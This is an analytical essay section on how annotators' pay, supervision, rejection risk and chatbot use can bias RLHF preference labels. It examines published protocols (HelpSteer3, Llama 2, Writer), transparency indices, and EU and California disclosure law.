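In *Between Subjectivity and Imposition*, Miceli, Schuessler and Yang (2020) describe several weeks of fieldwork in 2019 at two companies that labelled images for clients. The company in Buenos Aires had about 200 salaried data workers, most of them young people from very poor neighbourhoods. The one in Sofia gave piecework to about 60 freelancers, who were refugees and migrants from the Middle East. The researchers held 24 interviews in all, including some with managers at other firms and engineers who use such labels.

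Annotators on one project in Buenos Aires had unusual freedom. A large company asked several annotation firms to count and classify the vehicles in a petrol station's camera footage, and planned to hire the firm that did best. The annotators had to invent the categories and could decide whether an SUV was a car. Even so, a quality analyst said, "We try to guess what the client would value the most." A reviewer recalled being sure of her interpretation on an earlier project until the client rejected it, after which she concluded that she had been wrong.

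Staff at both companies usually referred questions up the hierarchy, from annotator to reviewer to team leader and, if necessary, to the client, and seldom settled them among themselves. When the researchers asked what quality meant, staff said in various ways that it meant doing what the client expects.

Most annotators did not feel that anyone was imposing anything on them. In Sofia, three of them sorted faces by sex, age and ethnicity for a facial recognition system. The client's email limited them to seven ethnic labels, including Caucasian, Korean and Latino, but no separate label for people from the Middle East, where the annotators themselves came from. The annotator who managed the project found the task easy and said nobody had asked him a question about it. People working from such a list may well agree with one another, but much of their agreement comes from the list.

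A developer who wants annotators to apply its own judgement may not object to them guessing what the client wants, since that is then their job. But the guess can be wrong, and these companies' practices could spread the error. When labels differed in Sofia, managers called the annotators together to standardise "everyone's understanding", so a manager who had misread the client would pass the same mistake on to everyone. If the developer wants to know what annotators themselves think, even a correct guess at the client's opinion is the wrong label.

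Miceli and colleagues observed the guessing and the meetings but did not measure how many labels changed as a result. They chose two firms with clear hierarchies because they expected to trace decisions more easily there, so these firms may not be typical.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Conceptualizing Precision Labor in Artificial Intelligence Training*, found something similar in China, where one of them interned for nine weeks at an annotation centre. Clients typically demanded accuracy above 95%, and one worker defined accuracy as "meeting clients' requirements". Managers enforced the targets with pay deductions, suspensions and unpaid retraining.

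A 95% target is reasonable for drawing boxes around cars, but for preferences it could force annotators to give up their own judgement. OpenAI's screened contractors agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. An annotator who agreed with a reviewer at that rate would disagree on about 27 of every 100 comparisons, and would have to switch to the reviewer's answer on about 22 of those to reach 95%. This is only an illustration, because the 95% figure covers many kinds of annotation project and clients may set lower targets for preference labels.

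### Rejection without recourse

In *Turkopticon*, Irani and Silberman argue that crowdwork relies on keeping workers invisible, and present a system they built so that Mechanical Turk workers could publicly review the buyers who hire them. Their later account, *Operating an Employer Reputation System* (2016), explains that workers wanted such a system because buyers can reject finished work for any reason and withhold pay. Workers must also agree that they are independent contractors, which leaves them without a right to the minimum wage.

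McInnis, Cosley and colleagues (2016) analysed 437 comments that workers had posted about Amazon Mechanical Turk's participation agreement in *Taking A HIT*. They found that having work rejected was a major risk for workers, who could lose pay because of unclear instructions, technical errors or dishonest buyers. Workers had little recourse, so they protected themselves by avoiding unfamiliar buyers and choosing low-risk tasks.

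Choosing low-risk tasks affects who labels what. If cautious workers leave ambiguous items to others, those items go disproportionately to people who worry less about rejection. Choosing a low-risk answer within a task is a further step that the comments do not establish, but the incentive is easy to calculate. Suppose an annotator believes one answer is better and expects the reviewer to favour the other. Submitting the honest choice has an expected cost of

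$$\Delta\,(w + sL)$$

where $\Delta$ is the extra chance of rejection, $w$ is the pay for the task, $s$ is the chance that a rejection leads to suspension, and $L$ is the income a suspension would cost. If $\Delta$ is 0.3, the task pays $2, $s$ is 2% and a suspension would cost $600, honesty costs $4.20 on average, or more than twice the pay for the task. For someone who could replace the lost income immediately, it costs only $0.60.

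Annotators who depend on the work for their income have the strongest reason to guess the reviewer's answer. They may be a minority. WageIndicator's *Ghostwork*, which covers research on European data workers by a team under ter Hoeven, reports that about 8% rely on the work as their main income. But the proportion may be much higher at a vendor that offers long hours to a small group, and these annotators would supply a large share of its labels.

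### Workers who help one another

Crowdworkers work within social networks, although buyers tend to treat them as separate people judging alone. Gray, Suri and colleagues, in *The Crowd is a Collaborative Network*, found these networks and report that workers help one another with the administration of the work, share news of well-paid tasks and reputable employers, and provide the company that office colleagues would. Suri, in *The Collaboration and Communication Networks Within the Crowd*, reports that this was true of the most active workers in 19 months of fieldwork in India and the United States, across four platforms. Yin, Gray and colleagues (2016), in *The Communication Network Within the Crowd*, then mapped such contacts among workers on Mechanical Turk.

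It is well documented that workers exchange advice about tasks and employers. If they also discuss which answers a buyer accepts, their tips would act as unofficial guidelines. A correct tip could make up for unclear instructions, but a wrong one would lead many annotators to make the same error while the developer counted their labels as independent. How much workers influence one another's preference labels is not well documented.

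Workers may also conceal who they are. For *Ghostcrafting AI*, Rahman and Sultana (2025) spent eight months studying online platform workers in Bangladesh. These workers coped with low wages and unreliable payment by masking their identities and avoiding platform fees, among other tactics. The study covers platform work in general, but if annotators do the same, a developer's records of their nationality or age will be partly false, and reweighting by those records could make the pool less representative.

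### A survey of American data workers

*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA, part of the communications union CWA) and the advocacy organisation TechEquity, presents a survey of 160 data workers in the United States and interviews with 15 of them, all from April to July 2025. The two organisations piloted the questions with union members and distributed the survey through social media and worker networks.

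People with a grievance are probably more likely to answer such a survey, so its percentages may overstate how common the problems are. Respondents worked for 28 vendors, in jobs ranging from rating search results to evaluating language models. The figures do not separate out the people who compared model answers.

| Respondents who | Share |
|---|---|
| had no job besides data work | 45% |
| waited at least three hours a week for tasks | 66% |
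| received pay while no tasks were available | 30% |
| had experienced a suspension | 31% |
| had to meet average times for tasks | 69% |
| found the metrics for staying in good standing completely clear | 14% |
| got tasks they lacked training for several times a week or more | 46% |

The text gives a figure of 31% but describes it as "nearly a quarter", so one of the two must be wrong. Of the workers who had been suspended, 88% received no pay during the suspension. A former worker for Outlier, an annotation platform, got back to work after three months only because a manager intervened. The worker suspected that an automated system had flagged the account without good reason.

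Unpaid waiting lowers the effective hourly wage. A respondent who earned the median wage of $15 an hour for the median 29 paid hours a week, and waited another eight hours without pay, would effectively earn $11.76 an hour. Someone who has waited all morning also has a reason to hurry once tasks appear, in case they run out.

More than half of the respondents with target times said that these were often too short to do the task accurately. One worker had five minutes to check videos that could last three hours, and would not be paid for extra time. A former Outlier worker described having five minutes to read, grade and comment on an essay-length text. These are workers' own accounts, but simple arithmetic shows that five minutes can be too short. Two answers of 1,000 words each take eight minutes to read at 250 words a minute, so an annotator with five minutes would leave more than a third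 unread, even without checking any facts.

It is less certain what annotators do when the target time is too short. They may choose the longer response, or rely on other cues visible at a glance, such as headings or a confident tone. But more than 60% of respondents said they sometimes skipped a task or passed it on because the target time was too short, and a third did so frequently every week. This prevents some hurried judgements, but it also means the hardest items go to people willing to rush them.

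Until late 2024, Google encouraged raters of its Gemini model to skip specialised answers that they lacked the expertise to judge, according to AWU-CWA and TechEquity. It then removed that option and encouraged them to rate the parts they understood. A rater who can't check a drug dose may still be able to judge the grammar, so a well-written answer with the wrong dose could get a higher score than a doctor would give it.

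Half of the respondents said the metrics for keeping their jobs were somewhat unclear, and 36% said they were very unclear. One worker had to reach 97% accuracy using documents that did not cover the range of answers they had to rate. A business specialist at Outlier said that a reviewer without the same expertise had marked down a response. Managers often discouraged appeals and advised workers to raise their average by doing more good work instead.

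A worker in this position might choose whatever seems hardest to criticise, such as the more cautious answer or a point near the middle of the scale. Favouring caution would bias the labels directly. Staying near the middle could affect which labels are used, because some developers discard weak preferences, as Anthropic did in 2022. If its workers had hedged on controversial subjects, those subjects would have supplied fewer of the labels that trained the model. No experiment has tied unclear metrics to either habit. Uncertainty can also make people work harder. Ho and colleagues' proofreaders found more mistakes when their target was vague.

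### Annotators who ask a chatbot

An annotator short of time can paste both answers into a chatbot and ask which is better. Sometimes the people in charge suggest something similar. In an August 2025 interview quoted by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, Andrew Lauzon, who rated Google's models for the vendor GlobalLogic, said raters had instructions to "just ask Gemini" when they didn't know something, instead of doing an hour of research.

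Lauzon's account cannot show how common the practice is in preference labelling. The controlled experiments of 2025 measured only how far people follow suggestions that an interface shows them. Schroeder and colleagues' crowdworkers, for instance, chose about twice as many of GPT-4's tags when they saw the tags first. Zhang and colleagues found that workers in the Chinese annotation centres sometimes deferred to a machine's output, treating it as a possible source of the correct answer. An annotator who chooses to consult a chatbot may trust it even more than someone who is simply shown its suggestion, or may use it only to check a fact.

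Suppose that 30% of annotators copy their verdicts from the same chatbot, which picks the longer answer in 80% of pairs, while the other annotators pick it in 50%. The longer answer then wins 59% of the time. Two annotators who both copy the chatbot always agree, which raises agreement across the whole pool from 50% to about 55%. The copied labels would also pass many gold questions, and they would match on repeated items if the chatbot gave the same verdict twice. A manager might conclude from these checks that the annotators had become more careful.

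The problem is worse if the chatbot belongs to the family of models under evaluation. If Gemini has learned a false claim, a rater who consults Gemini is likely to approve an answer that repeats it. The developer would then record the model's own mistake as a human judgement.

Annotators' use of chatbots is easier to detect when they have to write an explanation than when they only click on the better of two answers, because a chatbot's style may be recognizable in the writing. Not every use is harmful, since a chatbot can help an annotator find a source.

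### Distress and the taste for reassurance

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that working conditions could also change what annotators sincerely prefer. They use "rater state" to mean an annotator's mood, attention and emotional control while working. They hypothesise that sustained distress makes annotators favour answers that acknowledge feelings at once, validate them without conditions, mirror the user's emotions and delay practical advice. They call this style "survival level emotional authenticity".

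Distress may affect preference labels in two ways. Annotators may move between safety work, where they read violent or abusive material, and comparisons of ordinary answers, in which case the effects would be delayed and appear after the safety work. The comparisons may also be distressing themselves, if users write about abuse or suicide, and labels would then change within a session as disturbing prompts accumulate.

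The hypothesis leads to five predictions, most of which contrast it with ordinary training for a warm tone.

| | If distress has shaped the labels | If the developer simply trained for warmth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Annotators favour unconditional validation more as their exposure to distressing content grows | Their preferences stay stable |
| 2 | The model's validating style is strongest on prompts about trauma and loneliness and weakest on neutral ones | Warmth rises about equally everywhere |
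| 3 | Models trained by different annotators under different conditions differ most on prompts about trauma | No specific prediction |
| 4 | The model validates distressed users far more than it redirects them to advice or help | Validation and redirection are balanced |
| 5 | The model responds to borderline safety prompts, such as suicidal thoughts, with support | It refuses more often, in stock phrases |

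Only the first prediction concerns annotators directly, and testing it requires records that developers keep private. Those records rarely measure distress, so Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose proxies, including the share of sensitive prompts among an annotator's recent items, as well as session length and the gaps between judgements, both calculated from timestamps. An analyst could then check whether the labels change with these proxies after allowing for topic, model version and guideline revisions. If they don't, the hypothesis is weaker.

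Outsiders can test for the predicted style in finished models. The proposed audit uses 200 prompts, with 50 each on trauma, loneliness, neutral subjects and borderline safety cases, and collects at least five answers to each from every model. One measure is

$$\frac{V+1}{R+1}$$

where $V$ is the number of sentences in an answer that validate the user's feelings and $R$ is the number that redirect the user towards advice or help. An answer with five validating sentences and one redirecting sentence scores 3, and an answer with two of each scores 1.

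Finding the style would not reveal its cause. A developer might want a chatbot to console a grieving user but answer a question about spreadsheets plainly, which would satisfy the second prediction even if no annotators were distressed. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk list deliberate design as one of several alternative explanations, and accept that attributing the style to the annotators' state would require data on annotators or a controlled experiment. Their planned pilot only checks whether the measures work. It could not show what distressed people prefer, because it uses three versions of Tulu 3, an openly available model for which GPT-4o rated newly generated comparisons.

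They also say they have no direct evidence that RLHF annotators underwent such a change, or that it entered any model's training data. Reports of psychological strain come mainly from content moderation and safety labelling. The predicted direction is uncertain too. They base it on research into attachment and how moods affect judgement, but a worker who has read about suffering all day might instead become impatient with emotional answers. An experiment could show the same pairs to annotators before and after distressing work, but it would need ethical review because it might harm them.

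### Whether the problem is bias or power

The annotators in these accounts often had little say over their instructions, their deadlines or whether their work was rejected. In *Studying Up Machine Learning Data*, Miceli, Posada and Yang (2021) argue that clients and managers decide what counts as true, and that workers who could lose their income have little freedom to depart from it. They argue that research on "worker bias" therefore misidentifies the source of the problem, because it assumes that data has a true value and that workers depart from it because of their opinions.

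They give the example of Facebook's "real name" policy. In 2015 its software flagged the names of hundreds of Indigenous North Americans as false, and the company cancelled their accounts. If the problem is treated as data bias, the fix is to add more Indigenous names to the training data. That might have reduced the errors, but it would have left open who decides what a real name is, and whether Facebook needed the policy at all.

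Miceli and colleagues go further, arguing that data is always biased because it never represents an absolute truth. A developer can answer that bias requires only a stated target, not an absolute truth. But the developer then concedes much of their argument, since whoever sets the target decides which labels count as biased.

The right remedy also depends on which view is correct. Recruiting different people may help if annotators favour confident answers because of their own tastes, but if they do so because a reviewer rejects anything else, their replacements will soon learn to do the same. An experiment could distinguish between these causes by giving the same pairs to comparable annotators and letting reviewers withhold pay from only half of them. A difference between the two halves' choices would come from the rejection rule, not the annotators.

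The closest existing test is Ho and colleagues' proofreading experiment, in which workers without a bonus did worse when their base pay was guaranteed. The experiment measured effort rather than the direction of preferences, but it is some evidence against the claim that insecurity always makes the data worse.

Bad working conditions can be wrong even if they don't harm the labels. In the American survey, 53% of respondents said they were not paid for taking qualification tests. If that is unfair, it is unfair even if it had no effect on their work. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk likewise present data quality as a reason for better treatment in addition to the ethical one. If data quality were the only reason, a company that found its annotators were more accurate when frightened would have a reason to keep frightening them.

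## What a published annotation protocol shows

Outsiders can rarely watch annotators at work, so they depend on what developers publish about the annotation protocol, the full procedure for producing labels. Readers can use the protocol to work out which biases to look for, but it is seldom enough to establish whether those biases are present, because annotators may ignore a rule, and a rule they follow may change few labels.

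### What a full protocol would contain

Researchers have proposed several templates for documenting data. Datasheets for Datasets, which Timnit Gebru and colleagues first circulated in 2018, is a list of questions about a dataset's purpose, contents, collection and upkeep, including who collected the data and what they earned. The same year, Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed data statements for language datasets, which describe the annotators' age, gender, ethnicity, native language and training. CrowdWorkSheets, by Mark Díaz and colleagues (2022), focuses on annotation itself, including how the developer framed the task, chose the annotators and platform, and handled disagreement.

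These templates are for datasets in general, so they leave out some details that matter for preference labels, such as which version of a model wrote each answer. Adapted to RLHF, a full protocol would contain:

- what the labels are supposed to measure
- the guidelines in full, with the date of each revision, and any examples or training that annotators received
- how the vendor recruited and tested people, and how many failed or left
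- where annotators live, what relevant background they have, and how many labels each one supplied
- the rate of pay, whether it is per task or per hour, any target times, and what happens when a reviewer rejects work
- what annotators saw on the screen, including the order of the answers and any suggestions from a model
- which models wrote the answers
- the quality checks, and how much work failed them
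- how the developer combined the labels, and which ones it removed

Developers often leave out the reasoning behind these choices. Coyne finds that technical reports give it partially, implicitly or not at all.

### HelpSteer3-Preference

Outsiders have little open preference data to study. Lambert writes in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook, that as of 2026 no open model comes with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. One obstacle is that vendors' default contracts often prohibit buyers from releasing the data. The largest recent releases he names are Nvidia's HelpSteer datasets.

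*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes the latest of these, which has 40,476 comparisons of answers from 17 models. The paper prints the guidelines at length. Annotators rated each answer on five qualities, compared the two answers on a six-point scale with no option for a tie, and wrote a short justification. They could search the web but not use AI tools.

The guidelines rank the criteria for choosing an answer: overall helpfulness, then correctness, clarity, length and complexity. If two answers seem tied, annotators should slightly prefer the shorter one. Suppose a fifth of pairs are ties and the rest split evenly between the longer and the shorter answer. If everyone follows the rule, the shorter answer wins 60% of comparisons. A plain Bradley-Terry fit then gives it a 0.41-point lead, the same as the flattering answer had in the earlier example.

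Another rule may instead favour longer answers. Annotators should generally prefer answers that are clearer because of relevant extra explanation, or more readable because of their formatting, and both tend to add length. In one printed example, a model trained with the English-language reward model answered a request for a folk tune with a tutorial on musical notation, a list of software and tips for composers. Its answer before this training was far shorter. One example doesn't establish a tendency, but it is a reason not to predict a model's behaviour from a single line of the annotation guidelines.

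Some of the wording is also ambiguous. Annotators should use two aspects of correctness "in priority": following instructions and factual accuracy. This could mean that both matter more than any other aspect of correctness, or that following instructions matters more than accuracy. An annotator who takes the second reading would sometimes choose an answer that follows the instructions but contains a false claim.

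Two vendors, Scale AI and Translated, supplied more than 6,400 annotators. Scale handled general, science and coding prompts, and Translated handled prompts in languages other than English. Science annotators needed a relevant degree, coding annotators needed software engineering experience, and Translated's annotators had to be fluent in the language of the prompts. Wang and colleagues also report the share of annotators from each country, which differed between the pools. In the general pool, 85% were in the United States, Britain or Canada. In the coding pool, 25% were in the United States, 20% in India and 15% in Egypt.

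The total of 77 countries and regions is slightly too high because the table lists Britain and Greece twice each, under different codes. More seriously, the table shows how many annotators came from each country, but not how many labels they produced. About 20 people did most of the work in Anthropic's early data, which a table of countries would not have shown.

Wang and colleagues report that Scale aims for "fair and competitive pay" and shows its rates to workers on its platform, and that active annotators on Translated's platform earn at least their local minimum wage. They also describe channels for complaints and appeals. They don't give the rates or say whether annotators were paid by the hour or by the task, so a reader can't tell whether annotators had a financial reason to hurry.

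### How filtering raises agreement

Three to five people labelled each pair in HelpSteer3. Nvidia kept the three labels closest to one another, and dropped the pair if those differed by more than two points on a scale from −3 to +3. It also dropped a pair if anyone had marked both answers as invalid. The final label is the average of the three, rounded to a whole number.

This filtering can make a divided panel look unanimous. If three people rate an answer +2 and two rate it −2, the average is 0.4, which is close to a tie. Filtering removes the two −2 labels and raises the average to +2. If the labels are meant to record what people prefer, the procedure has discarded the preferences of two-fifths of the panel.

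Filtering also inflates the measured agreement. Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.89, and they partly credit the filtering for it. Weighted kappa penalises large disagreements more than small ones:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\text{average squared gap between two people's labels}}{\text{average squared gap expected by luck}}$$

Suppose that three people label every pair at random, without reading anything, using the six points −3, −2, −1, 1, 2 and 3. Of the 216 possible combinations, 60 have no gap larger than two points and pass the filter. In these 60, the average squared gap is about 1.47, compared with 8.6 for labels paired at random. Weighted kappa is therefore $1 - 1.47/8.6 \approx 0.83$.

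Nvidia's annotators were evidently not guessing, since reward models trained on their labels scored about ten percentage points higher than earlier ones on two outside benchmarks. The kappa of 0.89 is only weak evidence of this. The share of pairs that the filter removed would be more informative, because the filter would remove 72% of pairs if the labels were random, but the description of the dataset doesn't give that share.

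Published averages can suggest that annotators were biased without confirming it. On coding prompts, the average label favours the first answer by 0.13 points. Wang and colleagues call this a small position bias, and it is small compared with the spread of the labels. But with 8,857 pairs, it is about six standard errors from zero, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. As they point out, annotators may have favoured whichever answer came first, or better models may have appeared first more often.

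### A rule that explains a feature of the data

HelpSteer3's guidelines limit the justification for each choice to one or two sentences, typically 10 to 50 words. The previous dataset, HelpSteer2-Preference, had no such limit. The average justification fell from 483 characters to 215.

The new limit is a convincing explanation for the shorter justifications. The average justification in the old dataset was 483 characters, or around 80 words at about six characters a word, which would have exceeded the limit. The new average of 215 characters, or about 36 words, is well within it.

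| | HelpSteer2-Preference | HelpSteer3-Preference |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of justification | 483 characters | 215 characters |
| Mentions correctness | 67.7% | 49.4% |
| Mentions clarity or coherence | 66.5% | 49.5% |
| Mentions length or detail | 46.5% | 31.2% |
| Mentions helpfulness | 39.2% | 16.5% |

Given the rule, Nvidia's newer annotators probably mentioned correctness less because they had less room to do so. A reader who saw only the lower rows might conclude instead that they cared less about it.

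The limit doesn't fully explain the length of the justifications. Those for the multilingual prompts averaged only 144 characters under the same rule. A more compact script is probably not the reason, since the researchers searched these justifications for English keywords, which suggests they were written in English. A different vendor managed those annotators, which may have affected the length.

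The change in length also doesn't show that the limit altered anyone's choice. Having to write a longer justification might make annotators read more carefully or push them towards whichever answer is easier to defend. An experiment that varied the limit could test whether it affects choices.

### Llama 2

Meta's 2023 paper on Llama 2, by Hugo Touvron and colleagues, is an older disclosure from a large laboratory. Annotators wrote a prompt, chose between answers from two versions of the model, and marked their choice as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better. Meta used separate instructions for helpfulness and safety. It collected more than 1.4 million comparisons and did not release them.

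The paper describes screening in the most detail. Candidates took four tests, which covered reading and writing, handling sensitive topics, judging answers, and writing their own answers to prompts. In the judging test, they had to match the Meta team's preferences on more than 26 of 31 questions.

Meta's rule is a much stricter filter than the one in the earlier example, where 600 applicants agreed with the designers on 85% of items and 400 agreed on 65%. About 49% of the first group would pass under Meta's rule, and about 0.6% of the second. The second group's share would fall from 40% of applicants to less than 1% of those who pass. The paper doesn't report how many real applicants failed or why.

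Meta also used the strength of each preference in training. It subtracted a margin $m$, which was larger for stronger preferences, inside the usual loss:

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(y_w) - r(y_l) - m\big)$$

The loss required the reward model to score two answers further apart when an annotator called one "significantly better". If a vendor trains its annotators to use strong ratings, this loss will widen the gaps between rewards even if those annotators choose the same answers as everyone else.

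The vendors that labelled HelpSteer3 may have differed in how firmly their annotators judged. Scale's annotators mostly called one answer "better", while Translated's clustered around a tie. Wang and colleagues guess that Scale may have trained people to judge more firmly, or that Translated's multilingual prompts were easier because they came from an older collection. The coding prompts came from that collection too, but their labels follow Scale's pattern, so the source of the prompts doesn't fully explain the difference. The guidelines also allow different habits, because annotators can label a one-point difference in helpfulness either "slightly better" or "better".

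In the Llama 2 data, the share of "negligibly better" labels grew from batch to batch. Touvron and colleagues attribute this to the model improving, which made its answers harder to tell apart. That is plausible, but new annotators or revised guidelines could have had the same effect. Having the later annotators relabel some of the earliest pairs would help to separate these causes.

Touvron and colleagues summarise the criteria for choosing an answer without printing the full guidelines. They don't report what annotators earned, where they lived or which vendor employed them.

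### A company report from 2025

Commercial developers have disclosed less about preference data since then. One of the more detailed recent accounts comes from Writer, which sells language models to businesses and answered a questionnaire from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM). According to the resulting *Writer Transparency Report*, annotators used a structured rubric to rank outputs for helpfulness, factual accuracy and fit with the user's intent. They received detailed onboarding, and feedback on their early work to "calibrate their judgments". Writer used the rankings for direct preference optimization (DPO).

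The feedback may have led annotators to share their reviewers' tastes. Writer doesn't provide the rubric, the number of annotators, or the method for combining their rankings. It says it is "not aware" of labour practices at the third parties whose employees produced human data.

Other figures from Writer suggest that people produced only a small part of its preference data. Writer reports 20 million pairs of alignment data. At five minutes a pair and $15 an hour, labelling them all would take about 1.7 million hours and cost $25 million, but Writer puts the cost of the whole model at $7–8 million. Most of the pairs presumably came from existing datasets or from models. If so, even a complete account of Writer's annotators would leave out the main source of its labels.

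### From rule to practice to effect

To conclude that a rule biased the labels, a reader needs to know what the rule was, whether annotators followed it, and whether they would have chosen differently without it. A published protocol usually states only the rule. Released labels can help with the other two questions. For HelpSteer3's tie-breaking rule, a researcher could count how often the shorter answer won in pairs with only a slight preference. An unusually high share would suggest that annotators followed the rule, although they might have preferred shorter answers anyway.

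| Item disclosed | Bias it lets a reader suspect | What it cannot rule out | Further data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ties go to the shorter answer (HelpSteer3) | Labels favour short answers | Annotators ignored the rule, or other rules outweighed it | The same pairs labelled without the rule |
| Applicants must match staff judgements (Llama 2) | The pool shares the staff's views | The people who failed were careless | Failed applicants' answers, and their scores on items with settled answers |
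| Annotators' countries (HelpSteer3) | Labels reflect the tastes of a few countries | Country makes no difference, or a handful of people did most of the work | Labels by country on the same items; labels per person |
| "Fair and competitive" pay (HelpSteer3) | None in particular | Annotators rushed because they earned a fixed sum per task | The rate and unit of pay; time spent on each item |
| A ban on AI tools (HelpSteer3) | None, if annotators obeyed it | Annotators copied a chatbot's verdicts | How the vendor checked, and how many people it caught |
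| Only the closest three labels count (HelpSteer3) | Minority opinions disappear | The removed labels were mistakes | The removed labels, with their justifications |
| Feedback to calibrate annotators (Writer) | Annotators learn the reviewers' tastes | Feedback corrected only real errors | Labels from before and after the feedback |
| Average lean towards the first answer (HelpSteer3) | Annotators favour whatever comes first | Better models appeared first more often | The model behind each answer; the same pairs in reverse order |

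Statements of policy need especially careful reading. Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report* describes good practice for human data work, including pay above the local living wage and verified instructions for workers. Google says it helped to develop these steps, tried them on a few projects and later extended them across the organisation. CRFM gave this statement no credit because it is about Google in general and doesn't describe the people who worked on the model under review. Google may have adopted the policy, and raters employed through a vendor may still have found their instructions unclear, as some told the American survey.

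### How much companies disclose now

The questionnaires belong to an annual index that scores AI companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports an average score of 41 for 13 companies, down from 58 the year before. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

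The fall in scores exaggerates the change in behaviour, because the test became harder. Of the 100 indicators, 55 were new and only nine stayed the same. But some companies did withdraw information they had previously published.

Three indicators cover data that people produced for the model: its main sources, the instructions, and the workers' pay, location and protections. They belong to a group of 12 indicators on how companies acquire data. IBM scored 100% on the group, AI21 Labs 92%, Writer 58%, Google and Meta 33% each, Anthropic 25%, OpenAI 8%, and Midjourney, Mistral and xAI 0%.

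A company can score well on these indicators without describing its annotation. Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report* gives IBM the point for instructions because IBM states that it acquired no new human-generated data. Writer earns the point for labour practices by explaining that it doesn't know what those practices are. IBM, Writer and Google together earned five of the nine points available on the three indicators. Only Writer's point for instructions came with any description of how people labelled data.

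These scoring rules are defensible. A transparency index should reward a company for disclosing that it has no annotators, because that is useful information about where its labels come from. A developer's disclosure that it never asked its suppliers about pay is also useful. But the scores don't measure how well anyone can check the labels for bias.

A company could answer the indicator on labour practices in full and still leave out where many of its workers are, because the indicator asks only for countries with at least a quarter of the workers. Applied separately to each pool in HelpSteer3, that rule would identify the United States for general, science and coding prompts, and no country for the multilingual ones. India and Egypt would not be named for the coding pool, although together they supplied more than a third of it.

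### What the law requires

Article 53 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content used for training, following a template that the European Commission issued in July 2025. Developers must also keep technical documentation, which regulators can request.

The public summary deals mainly with where the data came from. It covers later stages of training as well as the first, so preference data falls within its scope, but it doesn't have to include the annotation guidelines, the annotators' pay or the method of combining labels. Under the Act's recitals, the summary should be comprehensive in scope but not technically detailed, and should take account of trade secrets.

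The technical documentation required by Annex XI goes further. It must describe how the developer obtained and selected its data, and any methods for detecting identifiable biases. Annex XI doesn't mention labelling by name, though Annex IV, which applies to high-risk systems such as software for screening job applicants, does list labelling procedures. The EU's voluntary code of practice partly addresses this omission for general-purpose models, because its documentation form covers the methods and resources used to annotate data. Developers give this information to the authorities on request, but the public has no right to see it.

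California's AB 2013 has applied since January 2026. It requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training data, and its definition of training includes fine-tuning. The summary must list the sources or owners of the datasets, the approximate number of data points, and any cleaning or processing. For labelled datasets, it must also describe the types of labels. A developer could apparently meet that last requirement by stating that people chose the better of two answers, without saying who they were or what they had been told to prefer.

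Neither law, then, gives the public the information in the last column of the table above.

### The case against full disclosure

A developer's guidelines record what it has learned, often at great expense, about making a good product, and a competitor could copy them quickly. In December 2025, xAI raised trade secrecy in a lawsuit to block AB 2013, arguing that the law would force it to give away valuable information about its training data.

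This objection is reasonable when applied to publishing current guidelines in full. It is weaker for the share of labels that a filter removed, or whether annotators were paid by the task, since neither would help a competitor much. A developer could also release its guidelines after retiring the model. Nvidia has published its guidelines, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, and the 2025 leak of guidelines suggests that secrecy may not last anyway. An existing contract is a real obstacle, but a large buyer can negotiate permission to publish before signing one.

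Google says it withholds the sources of its human data for security reasons, arguing that detailed information about training data would help attackers manipulate it. This is a clear risk for web data, because anyone who knows which sites a developer uses can try to plant text on them. Similarly, an attacker who knew the annotation vendor could apply for a job there. But last year's hourly wage, or the number of annotators who lived in Canada, would help an attacker very little.

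Annotators could also exploit a published check. Someone who knew HelpSteer3's filter would have reason to answer +1 or −1 whenever in doubt. A label of +1 is within two points of four of the six possible answers, while +3 is within two points of only three, so a cautious label is more likely to pass the filter. If annotators' pay or standing depended on passing, publishing the filter could lead them to label more cautiously.

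Developers can avoid most of this by publishing after the work is finished and by keeping the actual gold questions secret. A new project under the same rules would still be at risk. Secrecy also has a drawback, because annotators who don't know how a vendor judges them have to guess what it wants.

Workers' privacy is harder to reconcile with disclosure. If HelpSteer3's four pools were equal in size, each would have about 1,600 people, and a country listed at 0.1% would have one or two of them. A table of countries is harmless, but if Nvidia attached each person's country, profession and written justifications to every label, a former colleague might recognise the annotator. Annotators who had rated political answers could then face harassment or trouble with an employer.

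Using broad regions and random identifiers reduces the risk of identifying annotators, but it also removes detail that researchers need to find out whether a small group labels differently. Sharing the full records only with researchers who agree to protect them would preserve more of that detail. Annotators should also have a say in what is disclosed, because a company that cites their privacy as a reason for secrecy may be avoiding questions about how it treats them too.

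## What an audit of annotation work shows

An audit is an outside check on how a developer produced its labels, whereas a published protocol is the developer's own account. Some auditors examine working conditions, such as pay and contracts, and others examine the labels, for instance by having new people judge the same answers. Doing both is not enough to show that a working condition biased the labels, because a vendor that pays badly may also recruit different people or write worse guidelines. Showing that the condition caused the bias requires an experiment in which comparable annotators work under different conditions.

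### Ratings of online work platforms

The best-known audits of working conditions on online platforms come from Fairwork (2025), a research project based at the Oxford Internet Institute and the WZB Berlin Social Science Center. It most recently rated 16 online work platforms on five principles: fair pay, conditions, contracts, management and representation. A platform can earn up to two points for each principle, and can earn the second only after the first.

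The researchers read each platform's terms and policies, asked its managers for evidence, and surveyed 776 workers in 100 countries between February 2024 and January 2025. They award a point only when they find clear evidence that the platform meets a standard. A score of zero therefore doesn't prove that a platform breaks every standard, and a platform whose managers won't cooperate may score lower than it deserves.

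Several of these platforms supplied people for projects described earlier.

| Platform | Score out of 10 | Connection with preference data |
|---|---|---|
| Translated | 8 | Supplied the multilingual annotators for HelpSteer3 |
| Prolific | 5 | Supplied the participants for PRISM |
| Remotasks | 2 | Belongs to Scale AI, the other HelpSteer3 vendor |
| Upwork | 1 | Used by OpenAI and Anthropic in 2022 |
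| Mechanical Turk | 0 | Used by Anthropic in 2022 |

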